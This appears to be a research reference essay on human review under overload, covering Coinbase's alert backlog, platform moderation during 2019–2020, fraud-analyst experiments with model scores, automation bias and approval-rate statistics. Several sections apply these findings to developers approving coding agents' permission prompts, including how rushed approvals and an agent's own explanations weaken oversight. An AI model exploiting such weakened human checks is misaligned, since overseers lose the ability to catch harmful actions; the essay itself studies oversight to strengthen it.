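Lykouris and Weng simulated a queue that alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. Posts arrived faster than even nine reviewers could handle. The new rule came close to a benchmark that allowed for the limited staff. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that took account of how many reviewers were on duty but ignored the length of the queue.

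A second simulation had two types of post, and 95% of one type were harmful. A version of the rule that considered only the immediate benefit of each review never reviewed that type, because the line for the other was always longer. The software kept misclassifying the harmful posts because no reviewer ever corrected it. Lykouris and Weng solved this by moving posts of a little-understood type to the front of the line, one at a time. An overloaded team that always works on the most pressing cases could make the same mistake.

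*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can either answer a question or pass it to human experts. The paper proves that the best policy is to pass on a question when the model's accuracy is below a threshold that depends on the backlog. When the experts' queue is full, the model has to answer whatever the risk. In tests on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could finish each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for good results when they were slower.

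In both models, reviewers are always right, however long the queue. This makes overload look easier to manage than it is, because a company with a backlog will be tempted to rush reviews, which can lead to mistakes.

### Coinbase's backlog

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave in to that temptation. *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc*, its settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), describes what happened in unusual detail. Coinbase's software flags suspicious transactions after they have gone through. A backlog of alerts therefore delays no payments and gives customers no reason to complain, but it lets suspicious customers keep transacting.

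Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020. The company had not predicted the growth in alerts or hired enough people to review them, and by the end of 2021 more than 100,000 alerts were waiting, many of them for months. US financial companies have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it, but Coinbase filed some reports more than six months after it first knew of the activity. Regulators found signs of possible money laundering, drug dealing and child sexual abuse material in activity that the backlog had hidden.

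Coinbase told regulators that it would clear the alerts by the end of February 2022, and hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" them. In April it reported that the backlog was gone. But in March its own checks had found serious problems with some of the work, and in May it hired an audit firm to look at three contractors. The three (probably companies, given the volumes) had cleared about 73,000 alerts between them.

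More than half of the alerts the auditors sampled failed. One contractor failed on 96% of a sample of 186 alerts and another on 73% of a sample, though each of these samples covered only one kind of alert. Coinbase decided to review all of those two contractors' alerts again, about 52,000 of the 73,000, so the rushed review saved no work on most of the alerts.

Coinbase picked the three because their work already looked bad, so these failure rates don't describe the whole contractor force. A failed check may mean only that an analyst skipped a step or gave no proper reason for a correct decision, not that a criminal got away. Speed was also not the only cause. Coinbase offered training that did not suit such a large group, kept poor track of attendance, and at first had no way to audit the contractors' own quality checks. A slower project with the same flaws might also have gone badly, but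 the deadline made them hard to fix before the work began.

The size of the backlog was also a misleading measure of success, because it fell to zero whether or not analysts read the alerts carefully. Coinbase could see the backlog every day but had to wait until July for the audit results.

Like Coinbase, Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, grew faster than its review team. NYDFS (2025) found a backlog at the company. According to BankersOnline, Block's unreviewed alerts rose from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, partly because the company had not foreseen how its new customers would affect the number of alerts.

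### YouTube after the Christchurch attack

Some platforms have dealt with overload by removing people from the decision. In March 2019 a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. Viewers uploaded copies elsewhere, often cropped or watermarked so that software would not recognise them. At times a new copy reached YouTube every second, according to KETR's interview with Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019).

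YouTube's software normally flags a suspect video and a person then decides whether to remove it. A few hours after the 2019 New Zealand shooting, YouTube let the software remove everything it flagged, in order to speed up removals, according to The Independent. The company took down tens of thousands of copies of the video, along with some legitimate news reports, whose publishers had to appeal. Human review was still off the following Monday, according to Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019).

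Mohan blamed the volume of uploads, but volume alone may not explain the decision. At 20 seconds a video, one upload a second would keep 20 reviewers busy, and avoiding a long queue would take somewhat more. The software must have flagged many other videos too, which would raise the number further, but a company of YouTube's size could probably have found the people. It could not make review instant, though, and while each copy waited, more people could watch it and copy it again. YouTube judged that wrongly removing a news report, which it could restore, was the smaller harm.

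### The platforms without their reviewers in 2020

A much larger test came a year later, in March 2020, when the pandemic led YouTube and Facebook to send most of their reviewers home and rely more on software. The table compares the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly before the change, with the second. The figures come from YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and the digital rights group EFF.

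| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury posts | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury posts | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
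| Instagram: child nudity and exploitation posts restored | 16,200 | 10 |

(Tubefilter (2020) gives YouTube's first-quarter removals as 6.1 million, which would make the increase slightly smaller.)

YouTube chose to let software remove more content on its own rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check. It knowingly accepted more mistakes for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

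The appeals give only a rough range for how many removals were wrong. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of those it removed. The true error rate was almost certainly higher, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. Half of the appeals succeeded, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate for all removals was probably well below 50%.

YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers look at millions of videos that software has flagged and find nothing wrong with them. Much of the reviewers' contribution therefore doesn't show up in the number of removals, because they are stopping the software from taking down acceptable videos. Some of the roughly five million extra videos removed must have been ones a reviewer would have kept up, but it's impossible to say how many because YouTube changed how widely its software searched at the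 same time as it lost its reviewers.

YouTube limited the damage by mostly ceasing to issue strikes, its formal penalties for uploaders, over videos that no person had reviewed, and by assigning extra staff to appeals. In effect, it moved people from checking decisions in advance to correcting them afterwards, which works for videos because YouTube can put them back.

Facebook's action on hate speech more than doubled, while its action on suicide and self-injury posts fell sharply. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributes the increase to better software in English and wider use of automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, and the decrease to a shortage of reviewers. Reviewers judge many of the suicide and self-injury posts, and their decisions also help the software find identical or nearly identical copies. Losing one reviewer can therefore prevent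 many more removals than that person would have made by hand.

The recovery supports this explanation, since a fall followed by a recovery is better evidence than a fall alone. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that the number of suicide and self-injury posts Instagram acted on returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter. Action on child nudity and exploitation, which had halved, also returned to about its earlier level. Facebook still had fewer reviewers than usual but had assigned them to the most sensitive posts first. However, the software was also improving during this time.

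Other things clearly affected the numbers too. On Facebook itself, the number of suicide and self-injury posts acted on had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, mostly before the reviewers went home. These counts also don't include the posts the company missed. Facebook had so few people available that it stopped estimating how common violent posts and adult nudity were for that quarter.

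The shortage also reduced the evidence of mistakes, because Facebook could not always offer appeals and Instagram offered none. In the first quarter, Instagram restored 16,200 posts in the child nudity category after appeals, about 1.6% of its removals in that category. In the second quarter, it removed about 479,000 and restored 10. If mistakes were as common as before, more than 7,000 wrongly removed posts stayed down, although the restorations alone would suggest that Instagram had almost stopped making mistakes. Facebook did find some errors without appeals, and restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content.

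### One developer and many agents

An agent that needs approval stops and waits, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents, and requests cannot pile up by the thousand as Coinbase's alerts did. Under overload, agents sit idle while their user works through the prompts.

Suppose each agent works for an average of two minutes before it needs permission for something, and the user takes an average of 15 seconds to answer. With random variation in both times, and a user who does nothing but answer prompts as they come up, the averages are:

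| Agents running | Share of the user's time spent on prompts | Time until a prompt gets an answer | Share of time each agent is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 15 seconds | 11% |
| 4 | 43% | 21 seconds | 15% |
| 8 | 76% | 37 seconds | 24% |
| 16 | Nearly 100% | 121 seconds | 50% |

Doubling the number of agents from eight to 16 gets only about 30% more done, because the user can answer no more than 240 prompts an hour. Faster agents also bring the user closer to that limit. If the work between prompts took one minute instead of two, eight agents would keep the user almost as busy as 16 do in the table.

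An overloaded user could answer each prompt in five seconds, which would triple the number they can handle but leave little time to read them. They could also add allow-rules, run fewer agents, or hand the decisions to a reviewing model, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Or their employer could pay colleagues to share the prompts, which would shorten the waits the way a large moderation team does.

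We expect people to rush their answers or turn prompts off long before anyone hires more reviewers. Hiring is slow, and a colleague who doesn't know the task would need longer to judge each command. A faster answer or a new allow-rule takes effect at once and has no downside the user can see that day. Even Coinbase, which had money to spend and a regulator watching, had to redo tens of thousands of reviews from its first attempt to add staff.

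A good test would follow the same developers as they move from one agent to several. They should spend less time on each prompt, even for commands of similar length and risk, and loosen their rules soon after the waits get longer. The prediction would be wrong if they read prompts as carefully as before and cut back on agents instead. This could happen because a developer who is falling behind can close a few agents, whereas YouTube in 2019 could not tell the public to upload more slowly.

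## How accurate reviewers are, and what a model's score does to them

Reviewers with plenty of time still make mistakes. The analyst in the card shop example caught 60% of the fraud and wrongly refused 10% of the good orders, but those figures were illustrative. Two experiments with orders from one large online merchant measured these rates for professional analysts, who missed more than half of the fraud in every condition. The experiments also tested whether analysts do better when they see the model's risk score and an explanation of it.

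### Three analysts and 1,300 orders

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three fraud analysts 1,300 past orders from the merchant's review band to approve or refuse. Half the orders were fraudulent by design, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the first of the experiment's three stages, the analysts saw only the details of each order and the customer's history. In the second, they also saw the model's risk score. In the third, they also saw an explanation of the score, which listed the six facts that had moved it most, with those that lowered it in green and those that raised it in red. The explanations came in turn from three programs, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

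| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

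With the score, the analysts were a quarter faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than random guessing. The gain in speed was too large to attribute to chance. The loss of accuracy is less certain, because a drop at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the score had no effect.

The gap between the catch rate and the false refusal rate determines what a review is worth. It was 20 percentage points when analysts saw only the details and 5 points when they also saw the score. At the example shop's costs, a review could be worth buying only if it cost less than about $3.36 in the first case and about 90 cents in the second.

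Explanations widened the gap again, to between 13 and 19 points, mostly because the analysts refused fewer good orders, but the analysts still caught only 26% to 31% of the fraud. The differences in accuracy between the explanation conditions and the other two could all be due to chance.

The programs also gave different reasons for the same risk score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of the facts they listed. An analyst convinced by one explanation might have read a quite different one if the merchant had installed another program.

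### The same analysts, with a realistic fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the unusual set-up had distorted these results, so they repeated the experiment with the same merchant and the same three analysts, on orders the analysts had not seen. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real queue, and analysts could pass an order to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 orders. In two new placebo conditions, the explanations listed either facts picked at random or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

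Amarasinghe and colleagues also assigned a cost to each type of wrong decision. Approving a fraudulent order cost three times its value, partly because it risked attracting more fraud. Refusing a good order cost 80% of its value. Of that, 50% reflected a 50% chance that the customer would not complete the purchase some other way, and 30% reflected a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future orders would be worth three times this one. The "revenue lost" column below shows the total of these costs as a share of what the merchant would have earned from perfect decisions.

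| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
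| With random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

The score again made the analysts faster, but this time it raised their accuracy instead of lowering it. Nearly all of the improvement came from refusing fewer good orders, while the share of fraud they caught barely changed. Because missed fraud was the expensive mistake, lost revenue fell by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also tried many other prices and found no clear difference between the conditions.

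Accuracy is a poor measure in a queue like this one. An analyst who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. If all orders had the same value, that analyst would also have lost the merchant about 13% of its revenue, more than in any condition tested.

The score saved time mainly because analysts asked for help less often. It cut the share of orders they passed to a senior colleague from 5.9% to 2.2%. At ten minutes for each order passed on, that accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The analysts' own time per order fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. The senior colleague was the one person who might phone the customer and learn something new.

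The analysts were slower with explanations than with the score alone, and no better at their job. They caught a smaller share of the fraud in all five explanation conditions, but each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so this too could be chance. Real explanations did no better than random facts, but they did make the analysts more confident. The analysts felt sure of 12% of their decisions with details only, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They were less confident with random facts than with real explanations, so they could tell that something was wrong with the random facts, but they made much the same decisions.

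The difference in fraud rates may explain why the two experiments had different accuracy results. With the score on screen, analysts approved about 78% of orders in the first experiment and 81% in the second, although fraud was more than three times as common in the first. They seem to have expected the usual amount of fraud, which would badly hurt their accuracy in the first experiment, where half the orders were fraudulent.

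The second experiment is closer to the real job and deserves more weight. But both used the same three people and showed them the details first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may explain some of the extra speed. Neither experiment found that a score or an explanation helped analysts catch more fraud.

### Why people get the hard cases

These analysts reviewed only the orders left after the model had handled the easy ones, so a catch rate below 50% may not mean they are bad at their job. Software decided roughly 85% of all orders. Suppose an analyst would judge 99% of those correctly and 72% of the rest. With the same skill, their accuracy would be 95% if they reviewed every order but 72% in the queue.

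A fair comparison is therefore between an analyst's accuracy in the queue and the accuracy the model would have had on the same uncertain orders, rather than its accuracy on all orders.

The selection also makes the score less useful to the analyst. Every order in the band has a middling score, because orders with informative scores never reach a person. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model was picking up the same signals as the analysts, so its score added little to what they could already work out.

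When an agent asks permission for most commands, no model has removed the easy cases, so the user's accuracy can look excellent even if they check nothing. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the harmful commands.

### Error rates in content moderation

Social media companies publish more error rates than fraud teams do, but the rates measure different things. The best-known figure is from Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that Facebook's moderators "make the wrong call in more than one out of every 10 cases". Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, applied a 10% rate to three million posts a day and estimated 300,000 mistakes a day. Neither figure separates harmful posts left up from acceptable posts taken down.

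Meta has since begun to publish its precision, the share of removed posts that broke its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the average at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026.

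This figure resembles the 2018 one only by coincidence. Zuckerberg was describing moderators' decisions, whereas precision covers only removals, whether made by people or software, so rule-breaking posts that stayed up do not count against it. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two labellers and a third to settle disagreements (*Precision*, 2025).

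The table of 1,000 invented orders near the start of this reference shows how much the definition matters. The same analyst has several error rates:

- 10% of the good orders under review were wrongly refused (12 of 120).
- 16% of all reviewed orders got the wrong decision (24 of 150).
- 40% of the analyst's refusals were wrong (12 of 30).
- 23% of all refusals were wrong, counting the software's as well (16 of 70).

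Meta's precision corresponds to the last of these. Meta also reports wrongly removing less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That figure is low mainly because the denominator is hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which the company left alone. Short failures can also be hard to see in an average. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

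The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported that software handled 93.8% of rule-breaking content without human review and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to the trade site Global Dating Insights.

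Moderation decisions look much less accurate when judged by appeals. Users in the EU have contested about 165 million decisions with the platforms, which reversed about 30% of them, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Independent out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved.

The contested decisions are not a typical sample, as with YouTube's appeals in 2020, so both sets of figures could be right. Appeals can also mix wrongful removals with failures to remove. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, accepts disputes about posts that a platform left up as well as posts it removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, as Davies (2026) reported for Euronews, which is a tiny and self-selected fraction of all moderation decisions.

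The EU figures also come from imperfect reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports that eight large platforms filed in a new standard format and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

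None of these recent company or EU figures measures human reviewers' accuracy on its own. The best source for that is an experiment at Snapchat, reported in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024). In it, 25 experienced moderators each judged 2,400 posts, a third of them with no explanation. On that third, the moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. About 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who removed everything would have been right about 90% of the time. The answer key came from crowdworkers, so some of the moderators' apparent mistakes may have been the crowdworkers' own.

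### Automation bias

Reviewers may make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. A user who approves a harmful command because the agent gave no warning makes an error of omission. If the agent called the command safe and the user ignored signs that it wasn't, that would be an error of commission.

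De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research, much of it on pilots and doctors, that links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure. People show less of this bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions. They can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful tool after seeing it fail, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

Automation bias does not fully explain the fraud results. In the first experiment, the three analysts agreed with one another 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it, though only about one order in eight went to all three. If they had simply deferred to the score, they should have agreed more often when they could see it. The score may have led them to read less carefully without determining their decisions.

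The Snapchat moderators resisted bad advice fairly well. Calabrese and colleagues showed them some posts alongside the rule they had supposedly broken, and others with the offending words marked and labelled. They deliberately included some wrong explanations of each type. Neither type changed the moderators' accuracy, even on posts where the explanation was wrong.

Marking the words saved moderators 1.3 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. Quoting the rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. A moderator can read a short post in a few seconds, so a wrong label is easy to spot. Many users would find it harder to check an agent's description of a long shell command.

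### When people overrule a wrong score

The strongest evidence that people can correct a machine comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

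A software fault then gave some families the wrong score, mainly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

The workers clearly paid attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of similar cases before. But they closed about a third of the cases that carried the label, even though doing so required approval. They closed 43% of the cases that carried it only because of the fault.

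They also noticed families whom the tool had underrated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The visits that followed support their judgement, since social workers accepted more than half of the underrated families they investigated for services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

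Workers still investigated 57% of the cases that were given the label by mistake, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. The workers may also never have realised that a score was wrong, because someone who listened to the call and gave the score only modest weight would have made many of the same corrections.

In Douglas County, Colorado, the score had even less influence. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of team meetings covering 207 reports (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, and those with access to a score looked at it only after they had discussed the case. The researchers found only two cases in which the score changed the decision, both towards an investigation.

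When a score surprised them, the teams usually explained it away, for example by pointing out that the model didn't use the current report. They never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. They also had little use for mid-range scores, which one caseworker called "useless", yet every case in a fraud analyst's review band has a mid-range score.

Deciding first protected the Colorado teams from automation bias, but it also meant they got little benefit from the tool. If the score contained information they lacked, they mostly didn't use it.

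### What made the difference

The clearest difference between these cases is whether the reviewer had information that the model did not. The Allegheny workers had the phone call, which was not part of the score, and could look up the county's records themselves. The fraud analysts could also see the data behind an order, but the model had already scored much of it, and a reviewer gains less from data the model has already used.

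The time reviewers have for each case probably matters too. The Colorado teams had 12 minutes for each report, while the fraud analysts usually decided in under a minute. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that having time to inspect the records helped the Allegheny workers, though they did not measure this effect.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the score. The Allegheny workers had it, though they sometimes had to ask a supervisor. But the fraud analysts could overrule the score whenever they liked, so authority is not enough without a basis for disagreeing.

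Experience may help reviewers use what they know. The Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job without it. This could become a problem for human review of coding agents as more developers start their careers using these tools.

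No study here varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. Independent information seems most important to us, because without it even a reviewer with unlimited time and authority can only repeat the machine's reasoning.

### When the agent explains itself

A user answering a permission prompt may have little information beyond what the agent shows them. The agent chose the command and may also give the reason for running it. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

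The evidence from review queues predicts that a reviewer who sees only what the agent shows, along with the agent's own account of why the action is safe, will decide faster but no better. The evidence is stronger on decision quality than on speed. Explanations did not improve decisions in the second fraud experiment or at Snapchat, though they raised confidence in the fraud experiment. The evidence on speed is mixed, since fraud analysts with explanations were faster than those with only the order details but slower than those with only the score.

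A good test would show three groups of developers the same mix of safe and harmful commands. One group would see only the commands, another would also see the agent's account of each command, and the third would see each command with facts from a separate program, such as a list of the files it would delete. The agent's account should speed up decisions without widening the gap between the catch rate and the false refusal rate, while the facts from the separate program should widen that gap.

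The prediction would be wrong if the agent's account also widened the gap. That could happen because developers often know things about their projects that the agent does not. For example, an agent might explain that it wants to delete an unused test database when the developer knows that customers are using it. The explanation would reveal a mistake that the developer might have missed if they had seen only the command.

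## Why approval rates drift, and what they can and cannot reveal

Researchers could calculate the fraud analysts' catch rates because they already knew which orders were fraudulent. A working team often has only its approval rate, and companies infer a lot from it. Anthropic cited a 97% approval rate as one reason for removing users from most permission decisions in Claude Code. CyberSource's *Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017) found that North American merchants approved 89% of the orders they reviewed, and treated this as a sign that merchants were reviewing more orders than necessary.

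A high approval rate can mean that nearly everything in the queue is fine, or that reviewers are not checking the items. Whether you can tell which from the rate alone depends mostly on how common bad items are.

### What goes into an approval rate

If p is the prevalence, r the catch rate and f the false refusal rate, then:

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − r)

The approval rate is the share of items that are good and approved plus the share that are bad and approved. In the invented shop, 80% of the 150 reviewed orders are good. The reviewer approves 90% of the good orders and 40% of the bad ones, so the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%.

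The table shows the approval rates of a careful reviewer and a careless one in two different queues.

| Queue | Reviewer catches 90% of bad items | Reviewer catches 10% of bad items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of items are bad, reviewer refuses 2.9% of good ones | 97.01% | 97.09% |
| 15% of items are bad, reviewer refuses 5% of good ones | 82% | 94% |

In the first queue, the approval rate is almost useless for measuring vigilance. Telling the two reviewers apart would take roughly 360,000 decisions by the usual statistical standards. Even then, the false refusal rate would have to stay constant, because a drop from 2.9% to 2.82% raises the approval rate as much as the collapse in the catch rate does.

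In the second queue, fewer than 100 decisions would usually be enough, but only if the manager already knows the prevalence and the false refusal rate. An analyst who refused 18% of orders at random would also approve 82% but catch only 18% of the fraud.

The approval rate limits the catch rate, because reviewers can't catch more bad items than they refuse. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, half the orders were fraudulent, and analysts who saw the model's score approved about 78% of orders. They could therefore have caught at most 44% of the fraud, and they caught 25%. When bad items are rare, the approval rate may not limit the catch rate at all. If one item in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who refuses 3% of all items refuses 30 for every bad item in the queue, and so could catch all the bad items or none of them.

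Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. The results of Amarasinghe and colleagues imply that adding the model's score raised the approval rate by about six percentage points, almost entirely because analysts refused fewer good orders. Adding irrelevant facts alongside the score raised it by another five points, but the share of fraud caught fell from 49% to 30%. Some of that fall may be chance. A manager watching only the approval rate would have seen two similar rises and could not have known that only the second came with more missed fraud.

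CyberSource's reading of the 89% figure is doubtful for a similar reason. At the example shop's costs, a review pays for itself once an order has an 8% chance of being fraudulent. If every order in the queue had exactly that chance, the shop's analyst would still approve 86% of them. A queue can therefore have an approval rate in the high eighties even when every review is worth its cost.

### Fifteen years of merchant surveys

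The longest public record of approval rates comes from surveys in which Visa and its subsidiary Cybersource ask merchants what share of orders they screen by hand and what share of those they decline.

| Edition | Orders screened by hand | Share of those refused | Implied approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25% | 12% | 88% |
| 2021 | 20% | 17% | 83% |
| 2022 | 18% | 12% | 88% |
| 2023 | 19% | 15% | 85% |
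| 2024 | 25% | – | – |
| 2025 | 23% | 19% | 81% |
| 2026 | 21% | 18% | 82% |

The figures for 2019 and 2021 are from Cybersource's *2021 Global Fraud Report* (2021), and the next two rows are from Cybersource's *Global fraud and payments report 2022* (2022) and Visa (2023). The screening figure for 2024 and both figures for 2025 are from Visa's *2025 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2025).

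Since 2024, merchants have screened fewer orders by hand while refusing a nearly constant share of them. The fall looks less impressive in the longer series, where screening was already down to 18% in 2022 and the jump from 19% to 25% between 2023 and 2024 is bigger than the decline that followed. The real increase was probably smaller, because the 2025 edition used raw averages, whereas the 2023 edition trimmed extreme answers from many of its figures. A few merchants who screen everything by hand can raise a raw average a lot.

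The sample has changed too. It shrank from almost 2,800 people in the 2019 edition to 650 in 2021, then grew to 1,278 in 2026. Visa's *Masters of Balance* (2019) reported medians and advised against comparing its results with earlier regional surveys. In 2026, Visa included more merchants from Europe and Latin America. Merchants in those regions had screened 21% of orders by hand the year before, compared with 25% in North America and 24% in Asia-Pacific. If a fifth of the sample shifted from North America and Asia-Pacific to Europe and Latin America, the average would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly a third of the latest drop.

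Older regional surveys suggest that the share of orders reviewed manually has changed little. A survey reported by Digital Commerce 360 put it at 27% in 2011 and 25% in 2012. Chain Store Age's *Survey* (2016) gave 29% for 307 North American retailers, and CyberSource's 2017 figure for the region was 25%. Merchants have repeatedly said they want less manual review, and 63% in the 2023 survey planned to reduce or eliminate it.

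Approval rates vary much more between regions than over time. Visa's *Online Fraud Report 2017 Latin America* (2017) found that merchants there approved only 57% of reviewed orders, compared with 89% in the United States and Canada, although both groups reviewed about a quarter of their orders. Suppose analysts in both places caught 60% of the fraud and wrongly refused 10% of good orders. Fraud would then make up 2% of the North American queue and 66% of the Latin American one. If fraud instead made up 2% of both queues, Latin American analysts must have refused 43% of the good orders they saw. Differences in fraud levels and in analysts' decisions probably both contribute, but approval rates alone don't show how much each does. Visa suspected that Latin American merchants were turning away many valid orders.

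Rates also swing widely within a region. Merchants in Asia-Pacific refused about 7% of the orders they reviewed in the 2019 edition of the survey, 23% in the 2021 edition and 12% in the 2022 edition. Cybersource suggested that merchants might have lost confidence in automated decisions after a surge of fraud. The swing could also have occurred because different merchants answered the survey each time.

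Members of the Merchant Risk Council, the trade body for mostly large merchants, screened only 3% of orders by hand in the 2025 survey, while other large merchants screened 26%. A team that screens so few orders should be seeing the riskiest ones and refusing a much larger share of them. In 2023, members did refuse a larger share than other merchants, 21% against 15%. The most puzzling result is that by 2025 Visa found both groups refused about a fifth.

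Only 52 members answered the 2025 question, so the match could be a coincidence. Analysts may also have a sense of how many orders they should refuse and adjust their standards to reach that number. In the fraud experiments, analysts who saw the score approved nearly as many orders when half were fraudulent as when 15% were, which supports the second explanation.

### People miss more of what they seldom see

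The best-known reason for a falling catch rate is that people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

As targets become rare, people seem to give up searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence can be sensible. At the example shop, where fraud costs $100 and a wrong refusal costs $20, an analyst with 15% fraud in the queue should refuse an order if its details are at least about 1.1 times as likely to come from a fraudulent order as from a good one. If only one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, the details need to be about 200 times as likely. Even a reviewer who judged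 the odds perfectly would therefore let a larger share of fraud through as it became rarer. Giving up the search early is harder to justify when a missed item is very expensive.

Professional training does not remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new US airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. Practice on common threats also helped them do better in a final round of rare threats than they had before the practice. During the practice, screeners were told whether they were right, which they had not been in earlier rounds, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing more threats from the benefit of feedback.

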